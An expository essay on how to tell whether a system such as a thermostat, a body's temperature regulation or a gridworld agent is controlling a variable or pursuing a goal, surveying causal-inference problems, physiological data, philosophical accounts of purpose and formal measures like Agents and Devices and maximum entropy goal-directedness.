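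This is a serious problem for methods that infer causes from correlations. Many of them assume Faithfulness, which means roughly that causally connected variables are also correlated, unless the layout of the causal connections implies otherwise. The assumption excludes cases where two causal routes happen to cancel exactly, because these are considered too unlikely to matter. But a control loop works by cancelling the disturbance, and it continues to do so when its parameters change. Given only the correlations in the table, a method that assumed Faithfulness would connect the disturbance directly to the action and leave out the controlled variable.

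Kennaway reviews several methods that researchers have extended to cover feedback or change over time, and finds that each makes an assumption that excludes loops like these. Checking the data for violations of Faithfulness doesn't help, because the correlations are faithful to an incorrect causal graph.

Kennaway's argument has limits. In the example of the voltage and current in a capacitor, frequent sampling can reveal a relationship that widely spaced samples hide. Experiments that disturb the system can also recover the causal links. The work is theoretical, so how much control loops distort real analyses of data such as gene activity or brain scans remains an open question.

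Proportional loops produce a different pattern. Once a loop with a gain of 50 has settled, the room's temperature changes by 1/51 of any change in the outdoor temperature, so perfect instruments would show a correlation of 1 between the two temperatures. But if the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the room's is only 0.1 degrees, and a thermometer with random errors of 0.3 degrees would reduce the correlation to about 0.3. The test works for both kinds of loop because it compares the size of a movement with the size that physics predicts.

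### Steadiness without control

A ball in a bowl also returns after a push, and under a steady push it rests a little way up the side, where gravity balances the push. Kennaway doesn't count such things as control systems, because they don't draw on a source of energy to hold the variable in place. Integral control looks different from the bowl because it leaves no lasting error under a steady disturbance. Proportional control leaves an error that grows in proportion to the disturbance, as the ball's displacement does under a small push. An observer who measures only the disturbance and the variable therefore can't tell a proportional loop from a bowl.

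A loop, however, acts on a reading, and an experimenter can falsify the reading. Suppose that someone tampers with the thermostat's thermometer so that it reads 2 °C too high. The heater now responds to *p* + 2 instead of *p*, and the room settles at

*p* = (*G*(*r* − 2) + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

With a gain of 50, a thermometer that reads 2 °C too high makes the room 2 × 50/51, or about 1.96 °C, colder. If the room would be at 0 °C without heating, it falls from 19.6 °C to 17.6 °C, while the thermometer still shows 19.6 °C. In an unheated cellar, the same faulty thermometer would have no effect on the temperature.

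In Kennaway's example, a candle placed near the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might start looking for a mechanism in the furnace that detects candles.

A variable can also stay steady only because it follows the one the loop controls. If the thermostat is in the hall and the doors are open, the bedroom also stays close to 20 °C. But if someone shuts the bedroom door and opens the window, the bedroom gets cold and the heating hardly responds.

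An action that opposes a disturbance doesn't establish what the system controls either. Marken points out that a heater near a thermostat's sensor makes the furnace run less, but that the same could happen if the system controlled humidity. Warming the air lowers its relative humidity, so a furnace used to keep the air dry would also run less. Running a humidifier would distinguish the two, because only a system that controls humidity would respond by heating the room more.

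Sometimes the controlled variable is a combination of quantities that no single instrument measures. In thermal physiology, for example, integrated temperature is *w* times core temperature plus (1 − *w*) times skin temperature. An experimenter could estimate *w* for shivering by finding changes in core and skin temperature that cancel. If an animal shivered as much as before when its core was warmed by 1 °C and its skin was cooled by 4 °C, then *w* × 1 = (1 − *w*) × 4, and *w* would be 0.8.

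Willett and colleagues had a related difficulty with the rubber bands. Their simulation fitted best when it placed the knot's reference position 32 pixels to the left of the dot and 10 pixels away from it vertically. Including this offset reduced the typical error in the predicted pen movements from 7% of their range to 3%. They attribute the offset to parallax, because the person saw the board at an angle from which the displaced knot seemed to cover the dot. The person was controlling the knot's apparent position, which differed from the position the researchers had measured.

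### Loops that the test can miss

A loop with a gain of 1 only halves the effect of a disturbance. An observer whose prediction from physics is too low by a factor of two would see exactly the predicted movement and conclude that there was no loop.

Kennaway warns that the disturbance must also be of a size and speed that the loop can counteract. Suppose the heater can add at most 25 degrees. When the unheated room would be at 0 °C, the heater has to add only 19.6 degrees. At −10 °C it would have to add 29.4, so it runs at full power and the room falls to 15 °C. Each further degree of cold then lowers the room temperature by a full degree, as it would without a thermostat. For the same reason, it is hard to study a loop by forcing its variable to a chosen value, because a push strong enough to do this overwhelms the loop, while a weaker push acts only as another disturbance.

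The speed of a disturbance matters in a similar way. The integral loop reduces a disturbance that rises and falls regularly to a fraction ω/√(ω² + *k*²) of its unopposed effect, where ω is 2π divided by the length of a cycle. If *k* is 1 per second, a disturbance with a one-minute cycle has about 10% of its unopposed effect, and one with a one-second cycle has about 99%.

Some loops act only outside a certain range. The illustrative body with two thresholds neither shivers nor sweats in air between 26.5 and 27.2 °C, and its temperature there follows the air degree for degree. An experimenter who tried only those air temperatures would conclude that nothing controlled the body's temperature. Blocking an effector can also mislead if another one takes over. Almeida and colleagues found that rats without a preoptic area couldn't hold their temperature while confined but could when they were free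 to move.

Finally, a controlled variable may vary widely because its reference value does. When Kennaway varied the reference value as widely as the disturbance, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the reference value and −0.031 with the disturbance.

### Signs of regulation in undisturbed records

Doctors often can't disturb frail or critically ill patients to see how they respond, but continuous recordings may offer a partial substitute. In Kennaway's simulation of integral control, the action varied more than 20 times as much as the controlled variable because it counteracted the disturbances. *A physicist's view of homeostasis* (Fossion, 2018) looks for the same contrast in the body. Over seven days of recordings from one healthy young man, blood pressure varied less than heart rate, and core temperature less than skin temperature. Blood pressure and core temperature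 varied symmetrically around separate day and night levels, while heart rate and skin temperature had lopsided distributions with a long tail.

Fossion, Rivera and colleagues (2019), in *A time-series approach to assess physiological and biomechanical regulatory mechanisms*, express this contrast as a single number. They convert each variable's fluctuations into percentages of its median, then divide the standard deviation of the effector by that of the regulated variable. They call the ratio α and expect it to be well above 1 in good health. These are some of their results, with one healthy person for each regulated variable:

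| Effector | Regulated variable | α |
|---|---|---|
| Skin temperature at the wrist | Core temperature | 3.18 |
| Breathing rate at rest | Blood oxygen saturation | 18.27 |
| Breathing rate while walking | Blood oxygen saturation | 6.27 |
| Heart rate, in 5-minute segments | Systolic blood pressure | 1.07 |
| Heart rate, over 2 hours | Systolic blood pressure | 0.83 |

Blood pressure is a textbook example of a regulated variable, but it doesn't fit the pattern. Fossion and colleagues suggest that the body regulates its overall blood pressure, while individual organs use pressure as an effector to keep their own blood flow steady. That may well be true, but it makes α less useful for discovering regulated variables, because someone who didn't already know the roles of heart rate and blood pressure couldn't work them out from a ratio close to 1.

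A high ratio isn't conclusive either, because a variable can be steady for passive reasons. The middle of a large stone in the sun changes temperature less than its surface, and surrounding tissue likewise shields the body's core. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, and the way haemoglobin binds oxygen keeps it high until the oxygen in the lungs has fallen considerably.

Comparing healthy people with ill people gives somewhat better evidence. Fossion reports five-minute recordings from 30 healthy people, 30 with recently diagnosed type 2 diabetes and 15 with long-standing diabetes. In the healthy group, heart rate rose by up to 40% above its average, while blood pressure stayed within 20% of its average. In the group with long-standing diabetes, heart rate rose by no more than 20%, but blood pressure fell by up to 30%. We would expect this pattern if a weakened effector were letting disturbances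 through. But the healthy group's average age was 33 and the long-standing group's was 53, so ageing could account for part of the difference. Recordings like these are a good source of guesses for the first step of the test, but they can't replace applying a disturbance.

### What a successful test yields

A successful test identifies a controlled variable and lets the observer estimate its reference value. The variable doesn't always settle at that value. When the unheated room would be at 0 °C, the proportional heater adds 19.608 degrees and the room settles at 19.608 °C. At −10 °C, the heater adds 29.412 degrees and the room settles at 19.412 °C. If room temperature is plotted against the degrees added, a straight line through these two points reaches zero output at 20 °C, the setting on the dial.

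Fitting the body with two thresholds in the same way gives 36.8 °C, a value that no part of that body stores. The test can't show whether one loop or several hold a variable steady, or whether anything inside the system represents the reference value. Marken regards a successful test as evidence that the behaviour has a purpose, but a thermostat passes as clearly as the person with the mouse does. The result would also be the same whether or not the system made predictions or weighed one goal against another.

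## Is resisting disturbances enough to have a goal?

A thermostat, a float valve that keeps a cistern full, and a person tracking a target with a mouse can all pass the Test for the Controlled Variable. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the 1940s about whether resisting disturbances is enough to have a goal. Much of the argument concerns a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push. It resists disturbances too, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal.

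### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a short essay that grew out of this work was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

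*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy, and passive when the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological when it is controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the object keeps correcting what it does according to its remaining distance from the goal. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

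A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is teleological. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it ends before signals from the eyes could correct it. A clock isn't purposeful, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought machines and bodies could also fail in the same way. A machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots its target, corrects too hard and swings ever more widely. They compared this to how the hands of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

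Scientists had distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. Feedback removes this difficulty because a torpedo steers by its present error, so its future arrival doesn't have to cause anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the words "may be interpreted" were vague. They gained precision by defining "teleological" as "controlled by negative feedback", and by that standard a thermostat's behaviour is as teleological as a person's.

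### Taylor's objection and the marble

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose covers almost every object. Most objects end up in some definite relation to something else, and an observer can always call that relation the goal. For example, if a boulder rolls down a hill and comes to rest against the valley floor, an observer can call resting there its goal.

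The source of a system's energy is a poor guide to whether the system has a purpose. The 1943 classification rules out the boulder and the marble as passive, since the energy that returns the marble to the bottom of the bowl came from the push that moved it away. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, and a soaring vulture may well be looking for food.

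Gerd Sommerhoff proposed in 1950 to look instead at how well a response fits the circumstances. In what he called directive correlation, one cause affects both the environment and the response, and the two combine to produce the goal over a range of values of that cause. For example, the heater with a gain of 50 adds 19.6 degrees when the unheated room would be at 0 °C and 29.4 degrees when it would be at −10 °C. The room ends up close to 20 °C in both cases, but if the two responses were swapped, it would be at 29.4 °C in the milder weather and 9.6 °C in the colder.

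But the marble's response also fits its circumstances, because a stronger steady push moves it further up the side, where gravity pulls it back more strongly. Sommerhoff therefore added that the matched variables must be independent, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel adopted this requirement in his own account.

Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, illustrates Nagel's conditions for goal-directedness with human blood, which is normally about 90% water. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. The process is plastic, because it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent, because it adjusts to events that would otherwise prevent the goal. The variables that control it are also independent over their normal range.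 Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine of the 1940s that changed its own connections until its variables settled, was plastic and persistent to an unusual degree. A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it returns to the bottom from any direction and after any push that doesn't knock it out, so only the independence condition can exclude it.

### Does the independence condition work?

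Nagel excludes the marble because gravity makes its variables depend on each other, so only one restoring force is possible at any given position in the bowl. By contrast, no general law of physics makes the water content of the blood determine what the kidneys do.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that no version of this condition draws the right line. He tries several, and for each one he finds a system that it puts on the wrong side:

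| What must be independent | Problem case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the variables that govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature | It qualifies, because gravity doesn't determine the air temperature |
| Two restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet | It qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| Two restoring forces that also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles | They fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
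| The deflecting forces and the restoring forces | Any regulator that works | It fails, because it keeps the two kinds of force matched |

The coordination requirement would also disqualify the body's defences against heat and cold if Romanovsky is right that they belong to separate loops.

Nagel's more careful version requires the deflecting and restoring forces to be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weights on arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The balance comes from how the parts are connected, and no law of nature guarantees it.

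Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how the parts are arranged, since nothing would balance a push if the bowl were shattered. Nagel could answer that an unhitched governor's arms can still move freely, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. But a dent or a bump in the bowl would change the force at that spot, so across bowls of different shapes, position and force are as independent as engine speed and arm spread. Whether two variables count as independent depends on which parts of the system the observer treats as fixed, and Nagel gives no rule for choosing them.

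Requiring the causal connection to be complicated doesn't help, because a system can be very complicated and still have no goal. Bedau's example is an imaginary pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

A better test is whether the system has a sensor reading that someone could falsify, as a thermostat does and a marble does not. None of Bedau's pendulums has one either, since even the one that depends on traffic contains nothing that measures the position of the bob. This test is close to the 1943 idea that signals from the goal must correct the behaviour. It excludes the marble but not the kidneys or the thermostat, so resisting disturbances is not enough to have a goal, but correcting a sensed error may be. Taylor's objection still applies in a weaker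 form, because the float valve in a cistern also passes the test, and many people would hesitate to say it has a goal.

### An empty mousehole

In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised two problems that a sensor does not solve. One is that the goal object may be absent. The cat in the 1943 essay chases a real mouse and corrects its path as the mouse moves, but a cat waiting at an empty mousehole receives no signals from a mouse. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recount Scheffler's argument using the example of people who searched for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone and could never have received feedback from either.

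The problem is milder for a thermostat. Its goal would be a temperature, and it can correct towards that temperature even if the room has never been that warm or cold before. Goals that a system can't reach are still a difficulty. Suppose the dial is set to 40 °C, the unheated room would be at 0 °C and the heater can add at most 25 degrees. The room stays at 25 °C for as long as the cold lasts, so someone who looked only at where the system settles would take its goal to be 25 °C instead of 40 °C.

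One reply is to ask what would happen in other circumstances. If the unheated room were at 20 °C instead, the same heater would bring it to 39.6 °C, and if a mouse came out of the hole, the cat would pounce. This works for the heater and the cat, but no such change would let anyone find the philosopher's stone. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, prefers to stop defining goals by behaviour and to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A cat can have such a state even when there is no mouse. The state need not be conscious, but it must exist, and in Romanovsky's account of the body nothing stores a target temperature for a loop to compare with the actual one.

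Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. The waiting cat may be after a mouse, a meal or something to play with. Sweating cools the body, but it also wets the skin and removes salt. Experiments can often distinguish between such possible goals. In humid air, sweat evaporates slowly, so a loop that controls temperature should keep the glands working hard, while one that controls skin wetness should slow them down.

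Larry Wright, a philosopher who wrote about goals and functions in the 1970s, gave the more difficult example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took this to be the goal of the movement, but thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha suggests that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a goal and a function can differ in this way.

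Okasha adds that when one effect leads to another, people choose partly by convention which one to call *the* function, and probably also which one to call the goal. In a control loop, the variable the sensor measures is a less arbitrary place to stop along the chain of effects. If an experimenter added predators while keeping the light constant, and the plankton didn't move, light would be the controlled variable however much predators mattered to the plankton's survival.

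### Goals and the possibility of mistakes

The cat at the empty hole has made a mistake. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that the possibility of making mistakes is central to goal-directedness. A goal-directed action can come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or respond to the wrong thing.

Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent dangerous bleeding. The body has no receptors for injury itself, so platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which injuries reliably expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something that indicates an event requiring action but is not the event itself. A marker can appear without the event. For example, platelets sometimes respond to the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an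 artery, and the resulting clot blocks the vessel.

Markers also explain why animals stop eating in time. Food can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Stomach stretching and several hormones end the meal much sooner.

If Hill and colleagues are right, a goal can differ from a controlled variable. Someone who inflated a balloon in an animal's stomach and saw it stop eating might conclude that the animal controls how far its stomach stretches. Hill and colleagues would say that the goal is nutrition, that stretching is only a marker of it, and that the animal has stopped by mistake. The experiment can't show which description is right, because the animal would stop eating in either case.

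Hill and colleagues also object to treating "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as the same thing. They want to describe the phenomenon first and leave open what explains it. On this approach, clotting can be goal-directed even if nothing in the blood represents the prevention of bleeding.

### Where could the standard come from?

A mistake is a failure to meet some standard. When a candle near the sensor makes a thermostat shut off the heater in a cold room, the people in the room will call it a mistake, even though the thermostat has responded to its reading as it always does. They are judging it by their own standard, and for clotting or sweating to count as mistaken, the standard would have to come from somewhere else.

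On Wright's account, a system does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring about the goal, and if the system does it *because* doing it has that tendency. The second condition depends on the system's history, and natural selection or learning can satisfy it. A cat waits at a mousehole because waiting there has caught mice in the past, so its waiting is goal-directed even if this hole is empty. The marble's rolling also has a regular result, but neither selection nor learning made the marble roll for the sake of that result.

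Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argued that natural selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures. But Nagel later complained that Wright modelled selection on the choices of a conscious agent, and Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports this complaint with approval. The complaint seems too strong, since a trait can exist because of its past effects without anyone having chosen it.

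A more serious difficulty is that judging goals by selection history may identify the wrong goal. If evolution favoured the plankton's movements because they avoided predators, then by history alone their goal concerns predators, not light. Relying on history also makes present behaviour oddly irrelevant. If an exact copy of a person formed by pure chance, its sweat glands would cool it as well as anyone's do, but its sweating would have no goal because the copy has no history of selection.

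The biologist Ernst Mayr tied goals to evolution more directly, by requiring that an evolved program control the process. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which isn't goal-directed even though such a program controls it. Okasha doubts that such programs exist, since genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed list of instructions.

Bedau's criterion is benefit, so a system that returns to equilibrium isn't goal-directed if its return benefits nothing and nobody. He imagines a creature that balances using an organ containing a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a bowl on a table, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because the creature needs to stay upright.

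The example shows that the same mechanism can belong to something with a goal or something without one. Benefit is less convincing as a requirement for artefacts. Under this requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner in an abandoned house would lose its goal when its last owner died, even if it kept avoiding furniture and returning to its charger. Bedau rejects the idea that goals depend on human interest, partly because goal-directed systems would then exist only if humans did, but his own account comes close to implying this for artefacts.

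Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a stricter standard in their 2009 definition of agency. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity. It must be a source of that activity, changing its relation to the environment rather than only undergoing changes. It must also regulate the activity according to norms, which for living things come from the need to maintain themselves. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, since it maintains its own membrane, drives its own movement and dies if it never finds food. A thermostat fails because it doesn't build or repair itself and lasts just as long in a cold room as in a warm one.

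This is a definition of an agent, so a system could fail to meet it and still be goal-directed. The definition also doesn't require a unified agent, because a creature could keep itself alive through many separate loops without any process that weighs their goals against one another.

### Useful descriptions and degrees

All these accounts assume that whether a system has a goal is a matter of fact. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis.

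The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. An observer can predict a system's behavior from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. It works poorly for a marble but very well for a chess computer, whose next moves are hard to work out from its circuits. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system will do, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has beliefs and desires. Several researchers have since turned this idea into formal measures.

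A thermostat is a borderline case. An observer can describe it as wanting the room to be at 20 °C and believing that the room is colder, but the simpler rule "heat below 20 °C" predicts everything that this description does.

The main worry about Dennett's view is that whether a system has goals might depend on what the observer knows. Portia spiders hunt by taking long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they look as if they plan the route. Okasha describes experiments showing that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Someone who didn't know the rule would have found the intentional stance useful. Dennett could reply that a good experiment reveals where the stance's predictions fail, and that any observer can find the patterns it does predict.

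Okasha suspects that much talk of goals in biology is projection. The processes that people call goal-directed range from migration to wound healing, and we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream by studying how a tadpole becomes a frog. People also tend to see purposes where there are none. These processes may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. This is a strong objection to treating them all as one natural kind. It is a weaker objection to treating the narrower class of control loops as one kind, because they share a mechanism in which a sensed variable drives an action that changes that variable.

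If there is no sharp line, goal-directedness may come in degrees. Lee and McShea measure it with two numbers, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much the system's path lengthens as it starts further from the goal, compared with a perfectly direct route. They applied both measures to bacteria moving towards a chemical and to a person following a heat gradient, and found the two were partly independent, so a system could score well on one and badly on the other.

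The measures set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and they are intended only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. This restriction is necessary because a marble released anywhere in a bowl of thick syrup would go straight to the bottom and get nearly perfect scores.

The biologist Michael Levin attributes goals to cells and tissues. Tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places can still grow into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs move along unusual paths to roughly the right positions. Levin thinks the tissue is pursuing a goal, and he compares systems by how far their goals reach in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings and the next few minutes, while a person's may concern other continents and future decades.

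For Levin, such a description is justified if it helps experimenters control the system, for example by changing the shape at which growth stops without directing each cell. This is a practical test that a system can fail. But on a very long scale, we learn little about anything near the bottom by saying that it "has a goal". Nagel wanted to exclude the marble for a similar reason, since the word "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to nearly every process.

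### One sweating loop under every account

Suppose that the sweating loop in the illustrative body, which starts to act at 37.2 °C, works as Romanovsky proposes, without a stored target or any predictions. The accounts then give these verdicts:

| Account | Is the loop goal-directed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback (1943) | Yes | Excess heat causes sweating, which reduces the excess |
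| Directive correlation (Sommerhoff) | Yes | Hotter weather increases both the heat load and the sweating that offsets it |
| Persistence, plasticity and independence (Nagel) | Yes, on his more careful version | Cutting the nerve would let temperature and sweating vary separately |
| An inner representation of the goal (Okasha) | Doubtful | Nothing stores a temperature and compares it with the actual one |
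| Possible mistakes (Hill and colleagues) | Yes | The loop can respond to a marker of heat when there is no excess heat |
| History of selection (Wright) | Yes | Sweating exists because it cooled our ancestors |
| Benefit (Bedau) | Yes, as part of the body | Cooling is good for the person |
| Individual agency (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | It isn't an agent | The body maintains the loop, and the norms are the body's |
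| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely | "Sweat above 37.2 °C" predicts it just as well |
| Degrees (Levin) | Yes, to a small degree | It affects one variable, here and now |

The loop can cause sweating when the body doesn't need cooling. Chillies contain capsaicin, which stimulates some of the nerve endings that respond to heat, and many people sweat when they eat it in a cool room. Knowing that the room is cool doesn't stop the sweating.

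The accounts that answer yes agree on little else. Suppose a laboratory kept the same loop running in a patch of skin on a bench, where it cooled only itself. The loop would still correct its errors, so it would still have a purpose in the 1943 sense. Its evolutionary history would be the same, so Wright could still attribute a goal to it. Bedau could not, because the cooling would no longer benefit anyone. Hill and colleagues would have to explain what could count as a mistake when the patch had no body to keep alive.

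## Do measures based on predicting behaviour tell loops from agents?

By Dennett's test, a system has goals if attributing them helps to predict its behaviour, and several formulas now measure how much it helps.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let two kinds of explanation compete to predict the same behaviour. One describes the system as a device, a rule that leads straight from inputs to outputs. The other describes it as an agent that picks good actions for some goal. The calculation has three steps:

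1. List many possible devices and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Work out how probable the observed actions would be for each device, and take the weighted average.
2. Do the same for a list of goals. For each goal, find the best action in every situation, and assume that an agent takes it with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Average over all values of ε, then over the goals.
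3. Start with even odds between the two lists and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The averaging keeps the comparison fair. For any behaviour, a long enough list of devices will contain one that fits it perfectly, but that device's weight is so tiny that it adds little to the average.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares, where they moved a triangle among walls and four balloons. Their devices react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. A device can therefore face 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Their agents know the whole map, and each has the goal of reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon.

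They report negative log likelihoods, which are lower for better predictions. Each point is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
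| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Going straight to the balloon favours the agent explanation by 6.85 points, or about 940 to 1. The verdicts match what most people would say, but some depend heavily on the lists. For the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent list that allows goals to switch. Without switching, the agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation wins. The four goals also don't include avoiding walls, although someone watching the triangle turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them.

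The method gives a 92% probability that the random walk is a device. But assigning each of its 100 moves a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The method assumes that one of the two lists must be right, so the 92% means only that the device list predicted the walk slightly less badly than the other list.

This comparison could easily classify a control loop as an agent. Suppose the triangle had a sensor for the direction of the magenta balloon and always moved towards it. In open space it would take as short a path as a planner would. None of the 280 trillion devices on the list can sense a distant balloon, so the agent explanation would be chosen for lack of a suitable alternative. Adding devices with such a sensor could reverse the result even if the triangle stayed the same.

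### Why the thermostat sits on a knife edge

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple. The device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short and the device description is an enormous list of numbers.

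Suppose an observer records only whether a room is cold or warm and whether the heater is on or off. The heater could be following one of four fixed rules: heat only when it's cold, heat only when it's warm, always heat, or never heat. It could also be pursuing one of four goals: stay near 20 °C, stay away from 20 °C, get as hot as possible, or get as cold as possible. Each goal leads to a different one of the four rules. If the observer weights the options in each list equally and allows for mistakes in the same way, both lists give every possible record the same probability. The observer then gets no evidence for goals over rules, or the reverse, however long they watch.

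In the gridworld, though, agents have one error rate, while devices have a separate one for each situation. Suppose we apply those formulas to a thermostat that has acted correctly ten times in the cold and ten times in the warm. The device list gives this record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, and the agent list gives it about 1/42. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 74%, and it rises to 96% after 200 correct actions. This happens because the device list has two error rates to estimate instead of one, which lowers the probability it gives the record, and not because of how thermostats work.

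Orseau and colleagues also propose more general lists containing every possible computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of those programs contain a planner, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by a program that is longer by a fixed amount. Penalising slow programs gives such redescriptions less weight, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent list isn't penalised for time spent planning. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example by counting their length twice. Whether a thermostat is classed as an agent could depend on the size of that penalty.

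They acknowledge this, and call the result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer knows and can compute. They also point out that the intentional stance can fit an entirely reactive system very well, such as AlphaGo's policy network running without a search through future moves. A verdict of "agent" therefore doesn't mean that the system plans.

### Comparing a goal with chance

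In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They do not compare the utility function's predictions with those of the competing devices.

To get predictions from a utility function, they need to allow for systems that pursue it badly. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

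π(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′, *s*))

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *U* the expected utility, and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The number β says how reliably the policy picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. With *n* available actions, the measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

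The average is over what the system really does, and for a series of decisions the terms are added up.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the model go toward the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

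Using only the best β makes the units of utility irrelevant, since doubling every utility just halves the best β. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that anything counts as a rational agent if its utility function can be constant, because every action is then equally good. Such a description fits any behaviour but doesn't help predict it. Its MEG is zero, because the only policy it produces is random guessing.

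### What a thermostat scores

Suppose that a room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and that a device can turn a heater on or off. Heating the cold room or leaving the warm room alone makes it comfortable, with utility 1. Doing the opposite makes it uncomfortable, with utility −1. The calculation is the same as for the mouse:

| System | Right action when cold | Right action when warm | MEG for comfort |
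|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Planner that forecasts the temperature | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with a sticky switch | 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Heater that is always on | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |

A working thermostat gets the full score on MEG, and so does a planner with the same policy. MEG only measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than chance does, so the thermostat's score isn't reduced by the fact that the rule "heat when it's cold" predicts its behaviour just as well.

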